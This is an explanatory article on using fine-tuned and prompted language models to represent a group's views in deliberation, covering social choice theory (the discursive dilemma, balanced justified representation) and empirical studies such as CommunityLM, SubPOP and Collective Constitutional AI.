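# Fine-Tuned Language Models in Collective Deliberation, and How Faithfully They Represent a Group

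## What does it mean to train a language model on a group's text?

Since about 2022, researchers have trained language models to write on a group's behalf, using what its members have written. This text may be a statement that most members could sign, a guess at how the group would answer a new question, or a reply in the name of one absent member. Such models could be useful in public consultations and citizens' assemblies, where people write and say far more than any official can read. One concern is whether the text represents the group's members faithfully.

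Deliberation here includes weighing options with accurate information and diverse perspectives, and applying shared criteria to the trade-offs until participants find common ground for a group decision. This description comes from *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Chwalisz's study of 289 deliberative processes for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The process is slow, and Chwalisz advises at least four full days in person, with an opportunity for every participant to speak.

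### Why a group's words are hard to add up

Bringing many people together for four days is expensive. Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly of 50 to 250 people in *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* A written consultation is open to everyone, but the expense shifts to reading the replies. British government bodies run around 500 consultations a year and spend an estimated £20 million analysing the replies, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. That is an average of about £40,000 each, though analysing a single consultation can cost £100,000 and take months.

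Human readers also disagree about what they have read. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a review of the water industry that drew more than 50,000 responses, which an AI tool named Consult sorted into themes in about two hours. Two groups of experienced human reviewers who did the same sorting agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The announcement compares this with 83% for the tool, but that figure counts agreement with either group or both, which is an easier test. On F1, a standard score of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the tool reached 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups reached 0.74 against each other. So the tool probably sorts about as well as people. But the reviewers' disagreement makes them an unreliable standard, and sorting replies into themes is a less ambitious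 task than writing a statement in the group's name. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, adds that no automated synthesis is neutral, since compressing what people said always determines which parts of it an institution sees.

Some members of a group also contribute more text than others. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed transcripts from an online event in which 664 young Americans discussed electoral reform, a climate jobs scheme and inequality in groups of about ten. On the first day, 61 of 589 participants never spoke. Men spoke 34% longer than women that day and 54% longer the next, after allowing for race and education. Yet group opinion moved towards the earlier views of the more advantaged members in only 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how one defines advantage, which is close to chance. People can listen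 to a long speech without changing their minds, but a language model trained on the transcript might still give more weight to those who spoke longer.

The imbalance is far larger online. In *Discursive Equality and Everyday Talk Online*, Wright and Graham (2013) found that 0.4% of users on a British consumer forum had contributed 47% of its more than 25 million posts. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), Lisa Oswald and her colleagues had 520 Americans discuss politics in six private Reddit communities. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* reports that paying participants $2 for each day they posted a serious comment raised participation but only moderately reduced the dominance of the most active users. Text collected from such places therefore comes mostly from a group's most talkative members.

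The political scientist James Fishkin treats these difficulties as a single "trilemma", in which political equality, broad participation and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) take it up in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. A mass vote gives everyone an equal say but doesn't require anyone to deliberate with others. An open online forum has many participants and some deliberation, but organised and talkative people come to dominate it. A well-run assembly treats its members equally and has them deliberate, but it can't include a whole city. Platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh get round the problem of having too much to read by asking participants to vote on one another's short statements, then grouping people by their votes. The votes leave out much of the reasoning in what people write, which language models might be able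 to use.

### What training changes in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, has 124 million weights, and Chinchilla, the DeepMind model used in much of the work on group statements, has 70 billion. Developers first set the weights by running the model on an enormous amount of general text and adjusting them slightly at each position, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

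Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its most common form, it raises the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the set, given the tokens before it. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats, so the two copies differed only in their weights. They then gave both copies the prompt "Dr. Fauci is a", which refers to the American government's best-known adviser in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Democratic copy gave the word "hero" a probability of 10.4%. The Republican copy gave "hero" 2.1%, and its most likely word was "liar", at 3.0%.

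Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the model is the same after the exchange as before it. When using the model, the user gives it a prompt, which can contain an instruction, a question, or the full opinions of several people. The prompt affects the answer because every probability the model computes depends on the text so far.

Some systems also need a reward model, which is a language model changed to output a single number instead of a next token. Developers train it on human ratings to predict how much a person will agree with a text. The reward model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reads a question, one participant's opinion and a proposed statement, and returns a score for that participant. Its training data came from people who had each rated six statements on a seven-point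 scale. Each person's six ratings make fifteen pairs, and for each pair without a tie, the model was trained to give a higher score to the statement the person preferred. A social welfare function, a rule such as the mean or the minimum, can then combine the members' scores into one score for the group.

### Five residents and three designs

Suppose a council asks five residents whether it should close the high street to cars. B, C and D are in favour, and A and E are against. A writes 2,000 words and the others write 250 each. Three of the five residents favour closure, but three-quarters of the group's text argues against it, and A wrote two-thirds of that text.

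The council could use the 3,000 words as training data. A pooled-text model is a language model fine-tuned on a group's combined writing so that it answers as the group might. In an early case, Jiang and colleagues sorted American Twitter users by the politicians they followed and fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, each on about 4.7 million tweets from one party's side. They then had each model complete sentences about public figures and social groups, 1,000 times per prompt, and used the average sentiment of the completions as a measure of the community's attitude. The prompts contained a few words and none of the tweets, so the community's contribution was present only in the model's weights, without attribution to individual users.

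Those users had not deliberated with one another, and nobody had asked them the questions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a community's opinion instead of asking its members risks erasing individual voices. They respond that the model is an entry point and does not replace deeper engagement with the community. The council would also have trouble using this design because each party's tweets came to roughly 100 million tokens, and five residents' letters contain far less text. The design suits a town's whole archive better than a single meeting.

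A mediator model instead receives the residents' 3,000 words of opinions in its prompt. Developers train such a model to read several people's opinions and write a group statement, a text proposed as their shared position. Bakker and colleagues built one from Chinchilla. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented a successor, the Habermas Machine, which follows the same general design.

In this design, the people the model represents are usually not the people who trained it. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session because they wanted diverse opinions. Of the 3,211 people who took part in training and evaluation, 1,524 supplied training data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on statements that a language model had drafted from participants' opinions, rather than on participants' own prose. They kept only the drafts that participants rated at least 6 out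 of 7 for quality on average. Participants' agreement ratings were used to train the reward model, which then chose between new drafts. If the council used this system, B would read B's opinion in a text shaped by the judgements of earlier participants, who were paid volunteers in the United Kingdom and knew nothing about the high street.

A digital representative acts for one participant in a group process. The council would have five, and A's would respond to a draft statement in A's name. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for one part of this job, writing the critique that a person would give of a draft group statement, based on the question and that person's opinion. They trained on critiques by real participants, so here the model did learn to produce people's own words. But all representatives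 of a given model size shared the same weights. Their outputs differed because each prompt contained a different person's opinion, and sometimes further details about that person. The researchers also kept the 462 people in the test set separate from the 1,828 in the training set, so the model had not trained on text from anyone it represented in the tests. They intended the representatives for simulating group decisions and did not propose that they replace human accountability.

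Mediators and individual stand-ins can also work together. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), one agent per lawmaker writes a position, a mediator proposes several statements, and the agents evaluate them all. The mediator then drafts again using that feedback, for five rounds. The positions stay fixed, and no agent directly sees what another writes, so each lawmaker's view reaches the other agents only through the mediator's wording.

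If the council said its model was "trained on participants' text", the five residents would have good reason to ask which participants and which text. The council might have fine-tuned the model on their letters, or it might have pasted the letters into the prompt of a mediator that strangers had trained. The answer affects how someone can check the result. If A withdraws the 2,000 words, an official using a mediator can delete them from the prompt, run the model several times with and without them, and compare the statements. With a pooled-text model, the only sure way to remove them is to repeat the fine-tuning on the remaining text. But if a mediator's fault comes from its earlier raters' preferences, deleting A's letter will not fix it, because those preferences are in the weights.

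## Is there a single group view for a model to represent?

We can judge whether a group statement is faithful only after specifying what it should match. An official may want to know how opinion in the town divides, while a councillor may only want to know which side would win a vote. A statement can match one of these exactly and be badly wrong about the other. There are at least four possible targets, and they give different results even in a case with five residents and one street.

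### Four targets for five residents

One target is the distribution of opinions, meaning the share of the group that holds each view. Among the five residents, 60% favour closing the high street and 40% oppose it. A model would meet this target if about 60 of every 100 answers it gave supported closure, or if it reported the split. A pooled-text model that reproduced the residents' letters in proportion to their length would miss it badly, because three-quarters of the text is against closure. Researchers can measure the distance between two such distributions, but the council can't decide what to do from the shares alone.

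The majority position is to close the street, and A's 2,000 words don't change it. It also doesn't reflect the views of A and E, since the council would read the same sentence if all five residents had agreed.

Mediator models usually aim for the statement most acceptable to everyone. Suppose the residents rate two drafts out of 7. B, C and D give a permanent closure 7, while A and E give it 1. All five give a weekend trial 4. The permanent closure has the higher mean (4.6 against 4), but the trial has the higher minimum (4 against 1), so which draft is "most acceptable" depends on the social welfare function the council picks. Tessler and colleagues describe this choice as a lever that controls how much weight dissenters get. They also note that adding up scores assumes one person's 7 means the same as another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead,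 which avoids comparing scores between people. But with only two drafts, ranking them amounts to a vote, which the permanent closure wins three to two.

A third draft that said only that the high street should be safe and pleasant for all might get a 6 from every resident. It would then beat both other drafts on the mean, the minimum and the rankings of A and E, but the council would learn almost nothing from it.

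The remaining target is a short list of statements that represents the group's views in proportion. The council might read one statement in favour of closure, backed by three residents, and one against, backed by two. The list preserves the minority's reasons and leaves the decision to the council. Some systems aim for something between the last two targets. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* scores a single bridging statement on how well it fits each lawmaker, and then on whether it covers the different camps within the party.

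### When majorities contradict each other

The majority position is hard to write down when the statement has to give reasons, though it looks the easiest of the four. Suppose three councillors, Khan, Lewis and Moss, must report on the closure. They agree that the street should close if and only if traffic harms health and closure would cut traffic.

| | Traffic harms health | Closure would cut traffic | Therefore close the street |
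|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | yes | yes | yes |
| Lewis | yes | no | no |
| Moss | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Lewis thinks drivers would move to the side streets, and Moss doubts that the traffic does any harm. Each councillor's views are consistent. Yet the committee believes, by two to one on each point, that traffic harms health, that closing the street would reduce traffic, and that the street should stay open. If a model recorded the majority view on each point, its report would give reasons for closing the street but recommend keeping it open.

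Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem a discursive dilemma, and one of their examples is more extreme than the committee's. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three accept that the danger is serious, two that the guard would work, and two that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a statement that followed the majority's reasons would recommend it.

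Group judgments can also be inconsistent when members give numbers instead of yes or no answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total output of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too.

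The contradiction can also build up over months. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A council that consulted a pooled-text model on one question at a time could run into the same problem, because the model might match the majority each time and still give three answers that can't all be true.

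### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of alternatives to majority voting can't fix this. They consider any rule that takes each member's yes-or-no judgements on a set of linked claims and returns one set of judgements for the group. The group has at least two members, and the claims include at least two separate ones, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial.

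They require the rule to meet three conditions. Universal domain means that it accepts every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's views are rational. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if members swap views, so nobody's judgement has special weight. Systematicity means that the group's verdict on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

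The group's judgements must also be as rational as those of its members. For every claim, the group must accept either the claim or its denial (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts (deductive closure). The theorem states that no rule meets all of these conditions.

The example of the three councillors shows why. Let P be "traffic harms health" and Q be "closure would cut traffic". Two councillors accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group holds P and holds Q but denies that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the denial, but "P and Q" implies P, which the group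 has also rejected. For larger odd-numbered groups, the proof adds members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "P and Q" while half deny it, so the rule must accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

A group statement that argues for a recommendation takes a position on several linked claims. A model that must write one coherent text therefore has to violate at least one condition for some groups, and so would a more capable model. List and Pettit discuss several ways to resolve this conflict, and a language model could use any of them without telling the reader.

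The model could give priority to the reasons, and the councillors' report would then recommend closure, which only Khan supports. Or it could keep the majority's recommendation and drop a reason that most of the committee accepts. Neither choice is neutral, because groups often disagree about which claims should count as reasons and which as conclusions.

The model could also adopt all of one member's views, which breaks anonymity. If it copied Khan, the report would be coherent. A mediator that followed A's long letter and ignored the other four residents would also produce a well-argued statement, so the coherence of a group statement is not evidence that it represents the group.

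A more cautious model would state only what nearly everyone accepts. List and Pettit show that a group avoids contradictions if it accepts a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it, where k is the number of claims, counting a claim and its denial as one. With three claims, that means more than two-thirds of the members, which on this committee is everyone. The councillors are not unanimous on any claim in the table, so the report would be blank.

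The last way to avoid the problem works only for some groups. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for every claim, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent because that person is. Khan, Lewis and Moss can't be lined up this way, since whoever stands in the middle disagrees with both neighbours on at least one claim. Discussion might bring a group closer to such an ordering, though List and Pettit leave open how often it does.

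A model could avoid the dilemma by reporting that most of the committee accepts each reason but only one member accepts both. That report would be accurate and coherent, and probably the most useful thing the councillors could publish. But it would describe how opinions are distributed without giving the committee a position of its own. The theorem also doesn't establish how often real groups face this dilemma. It doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question with no reasons attached, and it matters more as a statement makes more connected claims.

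### A short list in proportion

A list of statements can contain contradictions without being flawed, because each statement represents different people. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows how to produce such a list with a language model and still prove something about its fairness. Each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, and uᵢ(α) measures how well statement α captures the view of person i. The method uses two kinds of query to the model.

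In a discriminative query, DISC(i, α), the model predicts uᵢ(α), the rating person i would give statement α, which they may never have seen. In a generative query, GEN(S, r), the model writes a new statement for a set of people S. The ideal statement makes the r-th highest rating within S as high as possible. When r equals the size of S, this maximises the lowest rating and gives a common denominator. When r is 1, it maximises the highest rating, so the statement needs a high rating from only one person.

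The fairness condition is balanced justified representation. Take n people and a list of k statements. The list meets the condition if there is a way to assign each person i to a statement ω(i), with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no coalition neglected. A coalition S is neglected if there is some possible statement α and some rating level ϑ for which

- |S| ≥ n/k,
- uᵢ(α) ≥ ϑ for every i in S, and
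- uᵢ(ω(i)) < ϑ for every i in S.

Suppose a set of people is large enough to deserve one of the k places, and a statement exists that they would all rate at ϑ or higher. Then at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at ϑ or higher. This guarantee is modest because it only has to hold for one member of the set.

To build the list, the model writes a statement that suits n/k people as well as possible, and the process adds it to the list. Discriminative queries then identify the n/k people who like the statement most. The process sets them aside and repeats with everyone else. Fish and colleagues prove that the finished list satisfies the condition if the model answers every query perfectly. At the start of the round in which a large enough coalition loses its first member, the whole coalition is still present, so the model could write the statement they all rate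 at ϑ. The statement it does write must suit n/k people at least as well, so everyone set aside in that round, including the departing coalition member, rates it at ϑ or higher.

With five residents and a list of two statements, n/k is 2.5, so a coalition needs three people. A and E are only two, so the condition would allow both statements to favour closure. The process itself would still give A and E the second statement, because B, C and D would leave in the first round. With a list of three, n/k falls to about 1.7 and the guarantee covers a pair. Whoever sets the length of the list therefore also decides how small a minority can be and still have a claim to a place on it.

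Fish and colleagues tested the method on American opinion about abortion in August 2024, for a later version of the paper. They recruited 100 US residents, matched to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The participants answered open questions, summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. GPT-4o, prompted but not fine-tuned, then answered the method's queries and produced a list of five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated these on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The researchers then assigned 20 of these people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating.

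Of these 100 people, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a level below "well". The researchers used these same ratings to assign the statements, which inflated the results equally for this list and the comparison list. For the comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the participants' written answers and asked for five statements at once, and 78 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings. Much of the success may therefore come from having five statements on a subject where most positions are familiar. The lists differed slightly more in the search for neglected coalitions. A coalition needed 20 people, but the largest group that preferred a statement from the other list in the required way had five people when the new method's list was tested and nine when the comparison list was. This check covered only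 the ten statements that people had rated, whereas the guarantee covers every possible statement.

The list represents views roughly in proportion to their support. Three of its five statements say nearly the same thing, that abortion should be legal and a woman's own choice. One says it should be illegal in most cases, and one takes a position in between. The repetition would be a flaw in a summary, but here it shows that about three-fifths of the group hold that view. About eight people in the first sample preferred an example statement that would allow abortion in the first three months and restrict it afterwards. No statement on the list represents them, because eight people are too few to be entitled to one.

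Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in the sequel *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, measure the list's length in words instead of statements. If nine people hold a view and one person holds the opposite, a list with a short statement for each side gives the impression of an even split. Under their version of the condition, the nine would get nine-tenths of the words. They also show that if the model's predicted ratings can be off by β points, and its new statements can fall short of the intended rating by δ points, the rating the process can guarantee people drops by 2β + δ points. No other method using such queries can guarantee more. In the abortion study, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and the worst errors must have been larger. On a seven-level scale, errors of that size leave little of the guarantee, so the ratings people gave in the second survey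 are better evidence than the theorem.

The sequel has no such ratings. It used comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about improving their city, and a language model scored the results in place of the residents. The new method scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.06 for a single prompt that contained everyone's comments. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated list. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of the participants' own statements revealed a neglected coalition.

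### Should a model match views that deliberation may change?

All four targets use the opinions residents held when they wrote their letters, but deliberation is supposed to change opinions. Suppose E opposes the closure because it would cut off the bus route, then learns at a meeting that buses could still get through. E might change sides, and a statement that matched the letters perfectly would then misrepresent the group. Fishkin designed his deliberative polls to account for such changes. Organisers survey a representative sample before and after it hears the arguments, and take the later answers as a sign of what the public would think given a better chance to consider the issue.

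Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, distinguish two standards for representing a group. The mirror criterion requires that people can recognise themselves in a picture of the group. The reflective criterion also requires that they have weighed their own wishes against other people's conflicting values. Revel and Pénigaud think that existing tools, from polls to language models, generally meet the mirror criterion, but that few ask participants to reflect much. They also deny that a group has a will that exists before and apart from any procedure for finding it. In their view, there are only "reasonable representations" of it, which can be better or worse.

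Revel and Pénigaud require a reasonable representation to respond to signals from the members and to change when their preferences really change. A model has no such signal about a discussion that hasn't taken place, so a mediator can't just write whatever it expects the residents to think after a good one. If it wrote that the group had come to support closure because E ought to be persuaded by the point about the buses, E could rightly object. Revel and Pénigaud would use these texts to help a group explore its own views, and they warn against treating them as binding decisions.

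The earlier views are also needed as a baseline, because without a record of them nobody would know that opinions had changed. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after deliberating through the Habermas Machine than before. Believers in deliberation would hope for this result, but a fall in disagreement doesn't show whether people converged because they heard a good argument or because they read a smoothly worded statement.

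The objection seems right about timing, but a statement still needs to match what people think. The council can compare a first draft with the residents' letters, since those are the only views it has. It should ask all five residents again before it publishes a final statement in their name.

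## What does a model learn from a group's pooled text?

A council with years of residents' letters on file might hope to save time by fine-tuning a pooled-text model on them and putting new questions to the model instead of the residents. This takes four steps: collect the group's text, fine-tune a model on it by next-token prediction, question the model, and compare its answers with what members say when asked. Without the comparison, the council can't tell whether the model is right.

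Jiang and colleagues carried out all four steps for CommunityLM, their pair of GPT-2 models of American partisans. Collecting the text took the most judgement. From about 1.07 million active American Twitter users, they counted as Democrats those who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. They set a lower threshold for Republicans, at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, because Twitter had far fewer Republicans. This left 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, and the researchers drew the same number of tweets from each group. They excluded tweets posted after 10 April 2020, the day their comparison survey began.

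### How the training loss weighs each author

The sum of log probabilities that fine-tuning raises is usually written with a minus sign and called the loss, which training lowers. Suppose person i writes nᵢ tokens. Let xᵢₜ be the t-th of them and cᵢₜ the text that comes before it. For a model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xᵢₜ | cᵢₜ; θ)

The first sum runs over people and the second over the tokens each person wrote. Every token adds a penalty, which is small if the model gave that token a high probability. Someone who writes ten times as much as another person therefore adds ten times as many penalties, and someone who writes nothing has no effect on the sum.

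Now take a single context c, such as "The high street should". Suppose person i wrote this phrase mᵢ times and followed it with the token x in a share qᵢ(x) of those cases. The penalties for this context add up to the least when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, which are

p(x | c) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(x), where wᵢ = mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ

The best-fitting model is therefore a mixture of the authors, each weighted by how often they wrote the phrase. Over the whole text, author i supplies nᵢ of the N terms in the loss, so A, who wrote two-thirds of the residents' words, has about two-thirds of the weight.

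Suppose A wrote the phrase eight times and the other four residents wrote it once each, in proportion to the length of their letters. A and E follow it with "stay open", and B, C and D follow it with "close". The model that best fits this text gives "stay" a probability of 9/12, or 75%, although three of the five residents want the street closed.

A real model only approximates this mixture. It starts from general training, and the opinions it learned there can affect its output where the group wrote little. Most long contexts also occur only once in the text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. But nothing in the loss favours counting A once.

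### One answer is one draw

If an official enters "The high street should" and the model happens to pick "stay", the next token depends on the longer context "The high street should stay". Only A and E wrote those words, so the weights of B, C and D drop to zero and A's rises to eight-ninths. The rest of the answer will probably read like A's letter. A second run might produce an equally fluent case for closure. Neither answer would mention that the residents disagree, because no resident described the split and the training only makes sentences like the residents' own more likely.

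The official could learn more by running the model 1,000 times and counting the answers on each side. The share against closure would usually land within three points of 75%. This estimates how the text divides, and more runs would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show that 40% of residents oppose closure. If the official set the model to take the most likely token every time, every answer would begin with "stay", and the count would no longer show how the text divides.

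Jiang and colleagues generate many answers for this reason, and they advise readers to rely on statistical patterns instead of single generated tweets. Each completion counted as −1, 0 or 1 in their sentiment average, so an average of zero could mean that nobody cares about a politician, or that half the community loves her and half hates her. Single generated tweets also pose a risk to the people whose tweets were used for training. With the prompt that worked best, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's also appeared in the training data. Many of these may be stock phrases, but a "typical" answer could also be one person's sentence, repeated without attribution.

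The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on both parties' tweets together, then started each prompt with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". In the survey test, this model picked the right party for 38% to 53% of the items, depending on the wording, while naming the Democrats every time would have scored 70%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the opposing sentiments cancelled out. Another possible reason is that a prompt can select some authors over others only if it resembles how they write, and few people begin a tweet by announcing their party. The council would face the same difficulty if it pooled everyone's letters and later asked the model what cyclists think.

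One remedy is to label each piece of text with its author. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) did this for recordings of school boards, city councils and appeal courts. Automatic transcripts usually give people labels such as "Speaker_1", which prevents a model from learning how the same person behaves across meetings. The paper identified the speakers and tagged actions such as proposing a motion. Fine-tuning on these transcripts cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, by 67%, and readers often found the simulated excerpts hard to tell from real ones. These results are good evidence that the model learned how the officials talk, but it could still imitate a councillor convincingly while arguing for something she opposes.

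### How well CommunityLM predicted a survey

Jiang and colleagues compared the models' output with data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. In the April 2020 survey, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labour unions and big business, from 0 to 100. For each of the 30 items, the researchers found which party's supporters gave the higher average rating and checked whether that party's model produced the more positive completions.

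Prompts of the form "Joe Biden is the" worked best, giving the right answer 97.3% of the time over five repeats, or on about 29 of 30 items. With the name alone, the score fell to 84.7%. The researchers compared the wordings on the same 30 items that they used for the test, so the top score is probably slightly too high.

A much simpler method, searching the tweets for a surname and averaging the sentiment of the results, did nearly as well, with 28 correct answers out of 30. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, also got 28 without fine-tuning when prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, but only with one of four prompt wordings. The fine-tuned model's advantage was therefore about one item. It may be more useful for names that people write in many ways, since searching for full names gave only 26 correct answers.

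The test is also coarse because it records only which party likes someone more, not by how much. Democrats gave Barack Obama 81 and Republicans gave him 30, while their ratings for Asian people were 69 and 63, yet each comparison counts as one item.

The models did less well in a finer comparison, which ranked the 16 public figures by each model's completions. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, came out high in both lists, but in the survey's average ratings he was 11th among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. The models had learned the tweets well, but the tweets were a poor guide to the parties, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter. The keyword search supports this explanation, because it also ranked Yang high, placing him first among Democrats and third among Republicans.

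*Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) nevertheless proposes using CommunityLM to measure how partisan worldviews vary from place to place, for use in policy. Thirty correct guesses about two national parties would not justify that use. It would require checking the models against surveys of the places concerned.

### Counting each respondent once

The model's probabilities can match the share of residents who hold each view if each resident supplies a single token. Suppose the council sends out a ballot with the options "close" and "stay open", and fine-tunes a model on the five answers. The loss now has five terms, one per person, and the best-fitting model gives "close" a probability of 60%.

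Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, use this principle on a large scale. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from a long-running American opinion panel, with the share of each of 22 groups that chose each answer. The groups include Southerners, Republicans and people with college degrees. The prompt names a group and asks a question, and the model gives a probability to each answer option. The loss is the average, over questions and groups, of

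D(p_H ‖ p_θ) = Σₐ p_H(a) log [p_H(a) / p_θ(a)]

where a runs over the answer options, p_H(a) is the share of the group that chose a, and p_θ(a) is the model's probability for it. Only the part −Σₐ p_H(a) log p_θ(a) depends on the model. This is the pooled loss again, for a group in which each respondent writes one token, after the pollsters have adjusted the sample to match the population. The researchers also gave every group the same number of training examples, so a large group couldn't crowd out a small one.

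The Wasserstein distance measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, for the model's distribution to match the group's. On about 500 questions with topics outside the training set, giving every option equal probability produced a distance of 0.178. The largest model, Llama-3-70B, reached 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after fine-tuning. On 133 questions from another organisation's survey, fine-tuning cut the distance from 0.160 to 0.096. Predictions also improved for age groups that were missing from the training data. The model therefore learned something general about how groups differ, but its answers were still about three times as far from the group's as those of a second sample of the same people, which would differ by about 0.031.

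Suh and colleagues think training on community text works poorly because some people are over-represented online. They tested an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, in which models fine-tuned on different communities' text each give an opinion and another model combines them. It picked the most popular answer more often than plain prompting did, but its predicted distribution of answers was at a distance of 0.285 from the real one, farther than if it had given every option equal probability.

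What a model learns depends on the training method as well as the data. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on individuals' answers to the World Values Survey in 12 countries. The most accurate model was trained on pairs of answers to raise the probability of a described respondent's real answer relative to a wrong one. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. But the standard deviation of its predictions was only half that of the real answers, down from 64% before this fine-tuning. For Nigeria, it was 11%. Sampling more randomly hardly increased the spread, so the model had learned to give many different people the same typical answer.

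In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded a smaller model for each answer in proportion to how many real respondents in that country gave it. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer. In the high street example, "close" would score 0.6 points and "stay open" 0.4. A model that matched the residents and said "close" 60% of the time would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always said "close" would average 0.6. Ziaei's model also shifted toward the most common answers, and the spread of its answers fell from 73% of the human figure to 21%. The logarithm in the SubPOP loss prevents a model from always saying "close", because giving "stay open" zero probability would incur an infinite penalty.

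A council that trained on ballots would get the proportions roughly right but leave out the reasons. For example, E would answer "stay open" without mentioning the bus route.

### Turning a public's votes into training principles

A group can also write short statements and vote on them, which keeps more of the content than a ballot and still gives each person one vote per statement. On Polis, which appeared earlier as Pol.is, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the platform's makers, explains how Polis groups voters. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most and place everyone on a map. It then uses k-means clustering to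 divide the map into groups of people who voted alike. About 2,000 of Bowling Green's 65,000 residents took part in 2018, and Boehmer and colleagues later used residents' comments.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used statements and votes collected on Polis to train a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), the researchers asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training couldn't meet, leaving 275 statements.

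To choose among them, the researchers computed each statement's group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Πg P(agree | g, s)

For each opinion group, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplied these probabilities to get the statement's score. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 77% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The votes in this study produced two opinion groups, and the cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. This process is stricter than majority rule because a large group can't outvote a smaller one, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. But it doesn't protect people whose votes don't form a group of their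 own, and a view held by 5% of each group would not reach the cut-off.

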